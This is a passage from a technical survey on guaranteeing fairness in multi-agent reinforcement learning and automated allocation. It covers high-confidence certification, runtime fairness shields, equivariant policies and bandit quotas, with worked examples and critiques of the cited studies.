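Seldonian algorithms avoid the problem by testing on separate data. The search can still produce too many candidates that fail the test, because it repeatedly looks for policies that do well on the same data. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) therefore doubles the width of the confidence interval during the search. This makes "No Solution Found" less common and doesn't affect the guarantee, which holds however the algorithm found the candidate.

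*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a policy already known to be safe to estimate the risk of a new one, giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. The method starts at the safe policy, moves gradually towards the new one, and stops before a cautious risk estimate exceeds the limit. It does this because choosing the most ambitious policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate. If the new policy is too risky, the result stays close to the safe policy, so the user still has something to deploy.

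For a team, however, limiting how far the joint policy departs from the safe one generally makes the agents' choices depend on each other, so independent agents would need a coordinator or shared randomness to carry out the policy. The guarantee is also on expected loss. If each unfair run counts as a loss of 1, the guarantee limits the chance of an unfair run on average over the data sets the team might have collected.

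*Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (Zhu, Wu and Zheng, 2026) studies how to divide a limited number of test runs among candidate policies that are already fixed. The goal is to find the policy with the best overall average among those that reach a minimum in every subgroup. The method concentrates on the comparisons that affect this choice. For example, if a policy is clearly worse overall than a fair one, there is no need to find out whether it is fair.

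The method was tested on records of 19,435 stroke patients who had received aspirin, heparin, both or neither. A treatment met the requirement if at least five in six patients (83.3%) in each age group, under 80 and 80 or over, were alive after two weeks without another stroke or major bleeding. Giving neither drug had the best overall rate, 88.0%, but reached only 82.5% in the older group. Aspirin alone was the only option that met the requirement in both groups, with 84.3% in the older group and 87.9% overall.

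After 6,000 simulated patients, the method picked aspirin 74% of the time, compared with 63% when it divided patients evenly. In a harder simulation with 100 candidate policies and 12,000 runs, it found the right policy 96% of the time, compared with 39% for a method that ignored the subgroups when deciding what to test. These success rates, measured over many simulations, are not certificates. The theory includes a stopping rule that limits the error rate, but Zhu and colleagues did not use it in these experiments because it would have needed too many samples.

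They also tried replacing the required minimum with a penalty on shortfalls. One policy had the highest average, 0.70, but scored only 0.05 in a subgroup where the minimum was 0.20. It won at penalty weights below 3, and the best fair policy won above 3. Near 3, the two policies' penalized scores were almost equal, so telling them apart took many samples. At a weight of 5, the search needed about 3,200 samples on average, compared with 850 for the strict minimum.

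For a team of agents, this kind of targeted testing is useful mainly when the subgroups are patients, wards or types of shift, because a tester can choose to run more night shifts, for example. Targeting adds little when the subgroups are the agents themselves, since every episode already shows how much work each agent did.

### When the environment changes

A certificate applies only to the test distribution. In experiments by GS and colleagues, one of the two policies that passed had failed in 2.9% of runs. Noise in its actions made almost no difference, but adding noise to its observations as well raised the failure rate to 68%. GS and colleagues therefore test a grid of conditions and certify a policy only for those in which it passes.

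A tester can sometimes certify a policy for a range of conditions by combining the results of separate tests. Suppose tests show that a policy is unfair in at most 2% of day shifts and 20% of night shifts. If 10% of shifts are at night, at most 3.8% of all shifts are unfair, which is within a limit of 5%. If the hospital increases night shifts to 25%, the figure can reach 6.5%. The certificate holds as long as no more than one shift in six is at night. Above that share, the hospital needs a new one.

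Similar methods exist for classifiers. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian algorithm by Giguere and colleagues that tests fairness for a future population. The user states each group's future share, either exactly or as a range, and the algorithm returns no model if it can't confirm fairness. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives guarantees that hold across a range of group shares, without requiring the user to know the actual shares. Neither method covers a change in how people within a group behave, which could correspond to night shifts becoming busier.

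If a policy will be used in many places, the tester should sample places as well as episodes. Suppose it passes in five randomly chosen wards, with 1,000 episodes in each. This is strong evidence about those five wards, but it supports claiming at most a 55% chance of success in the next ward, the same figure as for five successful training runs. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines both kinds of uncertainty. It computes a lower bound on performance for each sampled task, then uses the number of low bounds to bound the chance that the policy does badly on a new task. Running more episodes improves the bound for each sampled task, but the tester has to sample more tasks to reduce the uncertainty about new ones.

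### When agents keep learning or get replaced

A certificate no longer holds once any agent's policy changes, so it helps to know whether any agent has an incentive to change. To check this, Adalat and colleagues freeze all agents but one, train that agent further, and measure how much it gains. In the apple game, the gains in success probability added up to 0.21 across the agents. If those agents kept learning, their behaviour would probably come to differ from what the test measured. Small gains are less informative, because longer training might find larger ones.

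An equilibrium, in which no agent has a reason to change its strategy, can still be unfair. One algorithm that Adalat and colleagues use picks the equilibrium with the highest total value, so a large gain for one agent can make up for another missing its requirement. They therefore test the requirements separately, whether or not the agents have reached an equilibrium.

The most reliable solution is to freeze every agent and treat each update as a new policy that needs its own test. To keep the total error rate at 5% over any number of updates, the tester can allow a 2.5% error rate for the first version and 1.25% for the second, halving the allowance each time. With no unfair runs allowed, the first version needs 72 episodes, the second 86 and the tenth 194. Running this many episodes is practical in a simulator.

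If an operator has three possible replacements for an agent, the tester can test all three resulting teams in advance. If replacements come from a large pool, the tester can draw some at random and treat them like the sampled wards. But no test of this kind covers an arbitrary newcomer, because an agent that takes every task first can make any team unfair. A team that must accept arbitrary newcomers needs something that corrects decisions at run time.

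### When no fair policy exists

Some requirements are impossible to meet. If a run contains only two tasks, the most equal division among three agents is 1, 1 and 0, which has a Jain's index of 0.67. If one run in ten has only two tasks, no policy can reach 0.85 in more than 90% of runs, so none can meet the 95% requirement.

A penalty doesn't reveal this problem, because some policy always has the highest penalised score. The method of Zhu and colleagues can instead report that none of the candidates meets the requirement. But it tests only those candidates, and another policy might meet the requirement. Adalat and colleagues point out that proving a requirement impossible may mean ruling out every equilibrium, which learning from experience can't do.

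"No Solution Found" can therefore mean that the requirement is impossible, that the search missed a fair policy, or that the test was too short. A policy that only just meets the requirement is very hard to certify. More episodes can settle whether a particular candidate is good enough, but proving that no policy can meet the requirement takes an argument about the environment, such as the one about two tasks.

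The designer can then change the claim openly, for example by measuring fairness over a week so that short runs can balance out. Changing the environment may also help, for instance by combining short jobs into longer runs. Until then, the operator needs a way to divide the work. Chittepu and colleagues count "No Solution Found" as safe by definition and let the user decide whether to return to an earlier model. For a team of agents, returning to an old rota is fair only if that rota passes the test.

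## Enforcing fairness while the system runs

A shield is a component that checks each decision before it takes effect and changes any that would make a requirement impossible to meet. Suppose three agents have to complete twelve tasks with a Jain's index of at least 0.85, and their policies would give every task to the fastest agent. The final index reaches 0.85 only if no agent does more than six tasks or fewer than two. A shield can let the fastest agent do the first six tasks, but then has to give the remaining six to the other two agents. If they do three each, the final index is 0.89.

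An adaptive weight that keeps changing after training also responds to past shares, but it only affects what the agents aim for. A shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the agents have learned, because the shield changes their decisions directly.

### How a fairness shield works

Research on fairness shields mostly concerns a single decision-maker and the people it serves. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) places a shield behind a classifier that accepts or rejects people from two groups, such as loan applicants. For each person, the shield receives their group, the classifier's recommendation and the penalty for changing that recommendation. The penalty can be the same for everyone, or higher where the classifier is more confident. The shield then makes the final decision without knowing who will come next. After a fixed number of people, called the horizon,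 the two groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most a set limit.

To find the cheapest way of meeting the limit, the program works backwards from the horizon:

1. At the horizon, the remaining cost is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't.
2. One decision earlier, the program considers each person who might appear. It compares the remaining cost after following the recommendation with the remaining cost after changing it, plus the cost of the change, and keeps the lower figure.
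3. It averages these figures, weighting each by how likely that person is to appear.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every earlier decision.

An infinite cost means some possible future would break the limit, so the shield never makes a decision that leads there. The calculation needs only four counts, the number of people who have appeared from each of the two groups and the number the shield has accepted from each. The table for T people therefore grows roughly with T⁴ instead of exponentially. For 100 people, the table took about a second to compute.

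The probabilities in step 3 affect only the cost of the interventions. Even if they are wrong, the limit holds at the horizon in every run, as long as every person who can appear has a nonzero probability.

For example, suppose six people apply and the acceptance rates of groups A and B may differ by at most 25 percentage points. After four applicants, the shield has accepted two of three from A and the only one from B. The fifth applicant is from A, and the classifier recommends rejection.

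If the shield rejects the fifth applicant, A's rate falls to 2/4. If the sixth applicant is also from A, the rate can only become 3/5 or 2/5, at least 40 points below B's. The shield therefore has to accept the fifth applicant, which raises A's rate to 3/4. If the sixth is then from A, accepting them gives a rate of 4/5 and a gap of 20 points. If the sixth is from B, the gap is 25 points whether the shield accepts or rejects them.

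Suppose each change carries a penalty of 1, and the next applicant is equally likely to have any combination of group and recommendation. The intervention then adds a penalty of 1 now and 0.25 on average later, because the shield will need to make a second change only if the next applicant is also from A and the classifier recommends rejecting them. A shield can also intervene before it has to, if a small penalty now is likely to prevent larger ones later.

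A shield can always meet a limit on the acceptance gap by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, which makes the gap zero. A strict limit can force it to do this. If the limit is 5 percentage points and the first nine of ten applicants are from A and the last is from B, the shield has to accept all nine or reject all nine, because B's acceptance rate will be either 0% or 100%.

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on four standard datasets about income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit. Without a shield, the classifiers broke the limit on acceptance rates in 44% of cases and a limit on equal opportunity, which compares only people who deserved acceptance according to the data, in 65%. With a shield, they did not break either limit in any of the cases.

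Cano and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small in most cases. At a limit of 10 points, the loss was at most 9% for acceptance rates. For equal opportunity, it was 2–20% on three datasets but 52–60% on the German credit data. One likely reason is that whether a person deserved acceptance becomes known only after the decision, so the shield has to allow for both possibilities.

### Fair periods that add up to an unfair whole

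Some requirements apply repeatedly, for example at the end of every quarter, and cover all decisions so far. Reusing the same shield in each period doesn't guarantee this kind of fairness. Suppose ten people apply in each of two periods:

| | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 0 of 1 | 0 of 9 | 0 points |
| Second period | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 0 points |
| Both periods | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 80 points |

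The shield treated the groups equally within each period, but most of group A applied when it accepted everyone, and most of group B applied when it rejected everyone.

A shield can prevent this by keeping both groups' rates inside the same fixed band, for example 40–60%, in every period. A group's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in each period, so it also stays inside the band. The overall gap then can't exceed 20 percentage points, however unevenly the groups arrive.

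A very small group can make the band impossible to meet, since a group with one applicant always has an acceptance rate of 0% or 100%. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield can keep both groups' rates inside a band of width w if each group has at least 1/w members in the period, rounded up. For a 20-point band, each group needs at least five members. The shield can accept just enough people to stay at or above the band's lower edge, such as two of the first five and three of the first six. Each new member raises the required number of acceptances by at most one, so this works even when the group's final size isn't known in advance.

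A third design recomputes the shield at the start of each period, using all the decisions so far. The table shows the condition under which each design guarantees a limit on the acceptance gap, and the results over ten periods of 50 people. In the last row, n_A and n_B are the total number of people in each group at the end of the next period, and the condition must hold no matter who arrives during that period.

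| Shield | Condition for the guarantee | Condition met | Limit met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield reused | Equal numbers from both groups in every period | 0% | 95.7% |
| Fixed band | At least 1/w people from each group in every period | 43.8% | 83.1% |
| Recomputed shield | 1/n_A + 1/n_B ≤ limit + current gap | 100% | 100% |

If the limit is 10 points and the current gap is zero, 20 people from each group are enough for the recomputed shield. For equal opportunity, the shield's condition held in only 49.8% of cases, but the shield met the limit in every case.

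The band shield did worse than the reused shield it was meant to improve on. Its program imposes no requirement on periods in which a group is too small. Cano Córdoba (2025) explains in *Towards Responsible AI* that the shield "gives up" once it can no longer meet its condition and changes nothing until the next period. A designer could instead program it to keep the gap as small as possible.

The band shield also reduced accuracy the most, by 6–12% at a limit of 10 points on acceptance rates, compared with 2–9% for the reused shield and 0.5–2% for the recomputed one. But the recomputed shield needs a new table every period, which may be too slow for a service such as online advertising.

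### Random interventions that grow with unfairness

Earlier shields often do nothing until the limit is close and then overrule the decision-maker completely. The shields in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) instead intervene at random, with a probability that rises as past decisions become less fair.

Suppose a platform gives each advertising slot to one of two companies, and each should get half. Let m be the first company's share so far. The shield accepts every decision that moves m towards one half. If a decision moves m further away, the shield reverses it with a probability given by a formula such as 4 × (m − 0.5)². This probability is 4% when m is 0.6 and 25% when m is 0.75. The formula is called an energy function, and the share at which it equals zero is the pivot.

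A pivot at one half doesn't guarantee an equal split. If the platform chooses the first company 65% of the time, the share settles at about 0.615, where the platform's bias and the shield's corrections balance. When the share is 0.5, the shield must still reverse 15/65, or about 23%, of the choices for the first company to keep it there, so the designer has to put the pivot below one half. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner prove that the share then converges to one half with probability one. In the long run, the shield changes 15% of all decisions, the minimum any shield would need.

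They also give a short-term guarantee: after a starting period, the share stays inside a tolerated interval with a chosen probability. For an unbiased platform and an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, their bound on the probability of being outside after t decisions is

2 × exp(−t × 0.1² / 32).

This falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions, so their program calculates the probability exactly for earlier decisions and uses the bound for later ones.

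As stated, the theorem behind the bound also assumes that the platform's own rate is already inside the interval. It therefore doesn't cover a platform that chooses the first company 65% of the time, which is the kind of platform that most needs a shield. In a simulation with a rate of 30%, the shield brought the share into the interval and kept it there, but the theorem doesn't explain this result.

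Energy shields are more flexible than a table computed for a fixed horizon. While running, they use only the share so far and a formula. If the platform's rate is unknown, the shield can estimate it from the original decisions and still bring the share to one half in the long run. If the rate keeps changing, convergence to one half is no longer guaranteed, but the energy function above still keeps the long-run share between 0.25 and 0.75. However, energy shields do not guarantee that any particular run will be fair on a given date.

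Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner compared the designs on 18 combinations of dataset and classifier, with 500 people in each run. The final gap in acceptance rates averaged 2.6 points with the energy shield, 3.6 with the reused shield and 7.2 with the recomputed one. The shields intervened an average of about 25, 24 and 6 times, respectively. But the recomputed shield only had to keep the gap within 15 points, while the energy shield had a target of 7.5. An operator whose regulator checks a 15-point limit on fixed dates could therefore meet it using the recomputed shield, with about a quarter as many interventions.

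### What a team needs in addition

A shield for a team must track how much work each agent has done and how many tasks remain. It can then check a proposed assignment without a large table by calculating what the final fairness index would be if every later task went to whichever agent had done the least work at that point. If even this index is below the threshold, the assignment would make an unfair outcome unavoidable.

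Finding the least disruptive interventions is harder. Three agents and up to twelve tasks can produce only 455 sets of task counts, but ten agents and up to 100 tasks can produce about 47 trillion. Cano and colleagues also assume that decisions don't affect who arrives later, but giving a task to a slower agent changes what happens next. They suggest that the calculation could use probabilities that depend on earlier decisions.

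The simple check assumes that the job won't end early and that any agent can do any remaining task. If the job in the opening example stops after six tasks, the fast agent will have done all of them, and the shield will not yet have intervened.

The shield must also be able to assign work. A collision shield can often just forbid a dangerous move, but a fairness shield may have to make an idle agent work. If two agents stop after five tasks each and the third does nothing, the job remains unfinished and the fairness index is 0.67.

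*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a record of past shares can achieve without this authority. Its method leaves a trained policy unchanged but raises the probability of actions that help whichever objective has received less reward so far. This worked well in a simulation of two endangered species. In a crop simulation, however, a policy trained with PPO earned 700 from its best crop and 0.01 from its worst. The adjustment changed these to 724 and 0.03, while a policy trained for fairness earned 203 and 52. The adjustment multiplies the original probabilities, so an action that the policy almost never takes probably remains rare, and nothing in the method enforces a minimum.

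A central shield has to receive every agent's proposal and send back its decision before any agent acts. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), several smaller shields prevented all collisions in four grid worlds and scaled better to larger teams than a central shield. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), each of these shields covers part of the environment, and agents join or leave it when they cross its border. A later version merges the shields of nearby agents, which reduces communication. Dividing a shield in these ways doesn't carry over easily to fairness, because a task completed at one end of a hospital changes the whole team's fairness index, while collisions involve only agents that are close together.

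Each agent can also follow its own local rules without communicating. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such rules are generally stricter than a central shield, because every combination of the agents' permitted actions must be safe.

In the twelve-task example, if each agent may do at most five tasks, every way of finishing the job has an index of at least 0.85, and no agent needs to know the others' shares. But these caps rule out a division of 6, 3 and 3, which a central shield would allow. Caps of 6 for the fast agent and 4 for each of the others allow that division but rule out 5, 5 and 2. The paper's method certifies several sets of local rules before training and lets the agents learn which set earns the most reward. Here, that would probably be the caps of 6, 4 and 4, since they let the fast agent do more tasks.

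Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, build a similar requirement into training and apply it at every state the agents visit, not just on average. Their algorithm looks for the states from which the team can keep meeting the requirement forever, then maximises reward using only actions that keep the team within those states. Outside them, the agents try to reduce the violation.

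The algorithm provably reaches a generalised Nash equilibrium if transitions are deterministic. Because the agents improve their policies one at a time, the algorithm can miss safe states that they could reach only by changing their policies together. The deep-learning version only approximates the algorithm, so the proof doesn't cover it.

As explained earlier, Jain's index can't meet a high threshold at every step. A suitable rule for every step is instead that no agent may get more than two tasks ahead of another. If the team follows this rule through all twelve tasks, the final index is at least 0.96.

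### Corrections without a final check

Changing a system's output while it runs doesn't always enforce a requirement. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) uses a generative model to recommend how two negotiators should divide a set of items. The model turns random noise into a recommendation in many small steps. At each step, the program adjusts the result to reduce a weighted sum of penalties for giving a negotiator less than their best alternative to a deal, giving one less than a reference share, and giving the two unequal value.

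Singh proves that a strong enough adjustment raises the value for a negotiator who would be better off without a deal, but the proof covers only a single step. Whether the adjustments together produce an acceptable recommendation depends on the data. In the tests, at least 99.7% of recommendations gave both sides more than their best alternative. The difference between the two sides' values, divided by their sum, was 0.099, 0.021 and 0.006 on the three datasets, below the permitted 0.15. Singh lists these criteria as guaranteed or formally verified, but the tests only measure how well the recommendations meet them.

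Rounding can also undo the corrections. The model recommends a pair of values, and the program then looks for the nearest possible division of the items. If there is only one item and both negotiators value it equally, the model can recommend half the value for each, but the whole item has to go to one of them. A shield would need to check the final division and have a fallback if it fails, such as a payment to the other side.

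### Hidden bias, costly overrides and wrong counts

A shield can make a biased policy look fair, because people outside see only the corrected decisions. Logging the shield's interventions largely solves this. In the advertising example, an operator reading the log would see that the shield changed 15% of decisions, which equals the gap between the platform's own rate and one half. An operator can also run a statistical test on the policy without its shield.

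Shields work better when the policy is already close to fair. On the income data, with gender as the protected attribute and a 10-point limit on the gap in acceptance rates, the shield reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy by 1.9%. It reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained with a fairness penalty by only 0.4%. This is a good reason to keep a penalty in training even when a shield provides the guarantee.

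A limit on the gap also allows levelling down, since a shield can meet it by rejecting more people from the favoured group instead of accepting more from the other. A fixed band limits this because its lower edge sets a minimum acceptance rate for both groups.

The objection that shields override good decisions is harder to answer. The shield receives only a person's group and the penalty for changing the decision. Near the horizon, it will make any change fairness requires, however large the penalty, because the penalty for an unfair outcome is infinite. In a hospital, this could mean sending a slow agent to an urgent task. The designer can exempt emergencies, but the guarantee then covers only runs in which later tasks can make up for any unfairness the exemptions cause.

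Cano Córdoba points out that the data used to measure accuracy may be biased, so some decisions that look like mistakes may not be. This doesn't help with urgent tasks, where delay can do harm. If a human makes the final decision, a shield can correct only the recommendations, so it can't guarantee a fair outcome.

The guarantee also applies to the recorded counts, which may be wrong. Suppose the record shows 6, 4 and 2 tasks, but one of the fast agent's tasks was wrongly credited to the second agent. The true division is 7, 3 and 2, and the true index is 0.77 instead of 0.86. Requiring a recorded index of at least 0.95 would protect against any single mistake of this kind, because the true index would still be at least 0.85.

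Delays cause similar errors. If the record counts tasks only when agents finish them, an agent can start several tasks and exceed its cap before the shield blocks it. The program can avoid this by counting each task when it starts and correcting the record if the agent abandons it. Some information never arrives. Enforcing equal opportunity requires knowing whether each applicant deserved acceptance, but a bank can't observe whether someone it turned down would have repaid the loan.

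## Fairness built into the policies or the allocation rule

A designer can build a system so that some kinds of unfairness can't arise, rather than using a shield to correct unfair decisions after a policy has made them. For example, the designer can give identical agents the same policy or reserve some of the tasks for each agent. These guarantees hold however well the agents have learned, even before training.

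### One policy for identical agents

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, start from symmetry. A joint policy is equivariant if swapping the agents' places only swaps their actions. Write s for the state, π(s) for the agents' actions, and σ for any reordering of the agents. The condition is

π(σ·s) = σ·π(s).

What a robot does depends on where it is, regardless of which robot it is. Suppose robot 1 is by the door and goes left, while robot 2 is by the bed and goes right. If they trade places, robot 2 must go left and robot 1 must go right.

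Grupen and colleagues build fairness into the policies partly by giving all the agents' networks the same parameters. Sharing parameters isn't enough on its own, because if every agent feeds the same list of positions into the same network, they all choose the same action. Each agent's input also has to describe the state from that agent's own position, and the order in which it lists the teammates must not matter.

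They prove that an equivariant policy gives identical agents the same distribution of rewards:

1. Take any possible run and imagine the same run with agents 1 and 2 swapped throughout. If the swapped starting positions are as likely as the original ones, both runs are equally likely to begin.
2. At every step, the policy gives the swapped actions the same probability as the original ones. The agents are physically identical, so the environment also responds in the same way. Both runs are therefore equally likely from start to finish.
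3. What agent 1 earns in one run, agent 2 earns in the other. Any reward is therefore as likely for agent 1 as for agent 2.

The proof doesn't depend on the values of the network's parameters, so it also holds for an untrained network. To use it as a certificate, a designer only has to check the policy's form, the agents and the starting positions.

Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a related result about expected returns that doesn't require the agents to be identical. A symmetry of the game may translate one agent's actions and observations into another's. For example, a left-handed and a right-handed robot could count as interchangeable if the rest of the room can be mirrored. The starting positions and the policy must respect the same symmetry, and random exploration can break the symmetry if the noise differs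 between agents.

Agents can share a reward without being interchangeable. In Wang and Lawry's example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive agent 1's choice as their reward. Their returns are always equal, but only agent 1's choice affects them. If choosing 1 takes effort, agent 1 does all the useful work.

### What equal treatment still allows

The theorem concerns each agent's chances before a run, but not how the work is divided during it. Suppose three identical agents start at random places and follow the rule that whoever is closest to the first task does all twelve tasks. This rule is equivariant, but one agent does all the work in every run, so it is fair only on average, like the lottery in the first section.

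The rule also stops being fair on average if the agents differ. If agent 1 always starts next to the first task, it does all twelve tasks. If the rule instead gives the work to whoever arrives first, a faster agent will do most of it even when the starting positions are random. In both cases the policy is still equivariant, but the proof's other assumptions fail.

Equivariance can also make coordination harder. If two identical agents have one shift to cover and observe the same thing, they must work with the same probability. Because they choose independently, the probability that exactly one of them works is at most one half. Without equivariance, agent 1 could always work and agent 2 never, which would cover the shift with exactly one agent every time.

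*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that no single agent can repair this loss. In a symmetric game with a shared reward, if no small change to the common strategy helps the team, then no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. For example, if both agents independently work half the time and agent 1 switches to always working, the chance that exactly one agent is working is still one half, and the team improves only if both agents change their strategies.

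Usually the agents' positions break the tie. The same paper points out that a shared strategy doesn't lead to identical behaviour, because actions depend on the state.

### The cost of fairness in a pursuit game

Grupen and colleagues tested equivariance with three pursuers chasing an evader that moves at speed 1. The reward is 50 for a capture and -0.1 for every step without one. Over 125,000 training episodes, the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4. Speed represents skill, because a pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone, while slower ones have to cooperate. The tests at each speed used 100 runs for each of five random seeds.

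The pursuers shared the reward, so the question was who made the captures. Without a fairness requirement, two pursuers learned to drive the evader towards the third, which made most of them. With an equivariant policy, captures were spread much more evenly. (The measure gives the two helpers no credit, although they may work just as hard.)

Grupen and colleagues then tried a soft version of the same idea. Each pursuer has its own network, and the program penalises differences between the headings θᵢ and θⱼ that two pursuers' networks choose:

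λ × average of [1 − cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)].

This encourages equivariance only if the program feeds both networks the same pursuer's view. If it instead compares the directions the pursuers move, it rewards moving in parallel. Two pursuers closing in from opposite sides would then receive the maximum penalty, although their behaviour is symmetric.

The table shows how slow the pursuers could become before their success rate fell sharply.

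| Training | Success rate holds up until speed |
|---|---|
| Separate rewards, no fairness requirement | just above 1.0 |
| Shared reward, equivariant policy | 0.9 |
| Shared reward, penalty weight 0.1–0.5 | 0.7 |
| Shared reward, no fairness requirement | 0.5 |

The soft version increased fairness with little or no drop in the number of captures at pursuer speeds down to 0.8. This makes sense, because it hardly matters who makes the capture when any pursuer can do it. At lower speeds, the number of captures fell quickly as the penalty weight increased. All three pursuers had the same speed in every test, so the results show how the effect of fairness depends on the skill of the whole team, but not what happens when one pursuer is fast and two are slow.

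The soft version caught the evader more often than the hard version by giving up some fairness, and it does not guarantee fairness. Two pursuers' policies can agree in 99% of states and still give one pursuer every capture, if the remaining 1% are the states just before a capture. With a weight of 1.0, the soft version caught the evader less often than the hard version, perhaps because separate networks have to learn to agree, while pursuers that share a network have the same policy from the start.

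At speeds below 0.9, the team without a fairness requirement also scored as fairer. Grupen and colleagues explain that when a team makes fewer captures, its members share the failure equally. This explanation fits poorly with their other result, in which the same kind of team maintained its success rate at speeds as low as 0.5.

They attribute the hard version's losses to pursuers being unable to take different roles. But the hard version only rules out roles tied to a particular pursuer. It still allows roles based on position, such as having the furthest pursuer block the escape route, and the agents may simply have failed to learn these.

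An operator may also be able to get the same guarantee more simply by keeping the team with fixed roles and shuffling which pursuer runs which program before each run. Since the pursuers are identical, the team would capture just as often, and each pursuer would make a third of the captures on average. Rotating the programs instead would ensure that every pursuer has each role exactly once in three runs. Either way, somebody has to assign the programs, or the pursuers need a shared signal.

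### Reserving a share for each agent

Strict rotation can be wasteful when agents differ in skill, because the best agent gets no more turns than the worst. A quota reserves only part of the work for each agent and leaves the rest to be assigned freely.

Researchers have studied quotas mainly in multi-armed bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options without knowing how much each earns on average. Here the options are the agents who might receive the next task. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) presents a rule that guarantees agent i at least a fraction rᵢ of all tasks. Before each task, the rule compares the number of tasks each agent has received with the number it has been guaranteed so far. If any agent is behind, the one furthest behind gets the task. Otherwise, any learning algorithm may choose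 who gets it.

Suppose agents A, B and C are each promised 25% of twelve tasks, and the learner always prefers A.

| Task | Promised to each so far | Received by A, B, C | Behind | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | nobody | A |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1, 0, 0 | B and C | B |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 0 | C | C |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 1 | nobody | A |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2, 1, 1 | nobody | A |

The pattern A, B, C, A then repeats, and the final division is 6, 3 and 3, with an index of 0.89. If the job stops after six tasks, the division is 3, 2 and 1, with an index of 0.86. The shield in the previous section would have let the fast agent do all six tasks.

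Patil and colleagues prove that after every task t, each agent has received at least rᵢ × t tasks, rounded down, where rᵢ is the agent's quota. Several agents could fall behind at once, but only one can receive the next task. With k agents, the proof therefore divides shortfalls between 0 and 1 into k equal bands. Every quota must be below 1/k, so an agent's shortfall rises by at most one band each time the agent is passed over. At most one agent is in the highest band, at most two are in the highest two, and so on. Giving the next task to the agent furthest behind preserves this pattern, so no shortfall reaches a whole task.

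Guaranteeing each agent a minimum share also limits how much any one agent can get. With three agents, quotas of 23.5% each keep Jain's index at or above 0.85 in long runs, because the most unequal division they allow is 53%, 23.5% and 23.5%. In short runs, rounding can push the index below 0.85.

The rule has an optional tolerance that lets agents fall a fixed number of tasks behind. This reduces the loss of reward but can cancel the guarantee in a short job. In the example, a tolerance of three would let A do all twelve tasks.

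### What a quota costs

Suppose a task earns 0.9 on average when agent A does it, 0.7 when B does it and 0.5 when C does it. If there are twelve tasks and no quotas, A does them all and the team earns 10.8. If each agent must get at least 25% of the tasks, the team earns at most 9.0, a loss of 17%. The loss grows in proportion to the number of tasks, reaching 1,500 out of 9,000 after 10,000 tasks.

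The loss from having to learn who is best is far smaller. Patil and colleagues analyse UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks with experience. After 10,000 tasks in this example, their bound limits the expected loss from learning to about 2.6, compared with someone who knew the averages and respected the same quotas. The loss is small because the quotas already force the algorithm to try every agent often.

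The bounds on reward assume that giving a task to one agent doesn't affect later tasks, which is often false for a team in a shared environment. The quota guarantee doesn't need this assumption because it depends only on counting.

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares a strict quota with a random one. The strict quota reserves certain slots for each person in advance and lets the algorithm choose who gets the others. The random quota guarantees each person a minimum probability of being chosen for every slot, so it holds only on average. If teammate B is guaranteed a 25% chance of getting each task and the algorithm never raises that chance, B has a 39% chance of getting fewer than three of twelve tasks and a 3% chance of getting none.

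They tested the strict version on pairs of people playing Tetris together online, with results from 282 participants. In each of 30 turns, an algorithm decided which player would place the next seven pieces. It guaranteed each player 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns, and at 50% the players alternated.

Claure and colleagues expected higher quotas to lower the team's score, but found no significant difference, and the median score was actually higher with larger quotas. Weaker players trusted the system significantly more at 33% than at 25%. (The overall test of trust gave an F value of 3.17, which corresponds to p = 0.045, not the reported 0.025.)

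This is weak evidence that quotas don't lower a team's score. The study had no group without a quota, because in pilot games an algorithm without one had divided the pieces in much the same way as the 25% version. Weaker players also scored less per turn when they were guaranteed fewer turns, possibly because they made less effort. Robots wouldn't lose motivation, so a quota could lower a robot team's score more than a human team's.

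### A penalty in place of a quota

Instead of enforcing the quota, Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2022), in *On Penalization in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, apply a penalty for each task an agent is short of its quota. Under the best policy, an agent gets exactly its quota if the penalty is larger than the reward lost by choosing that agent over the best one, and no tasks if it is smaller.

In the example, choosing B instead of A loses 0.2 per task, and choosing C loses 0.4. With a charge of 0.3, B gets its 25%, C gets nothing and A gets the other 75%. Jain's index is then 0.53, compared with 0.89 under strict quotas. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, any charge above 1 makes the quotas optimal.

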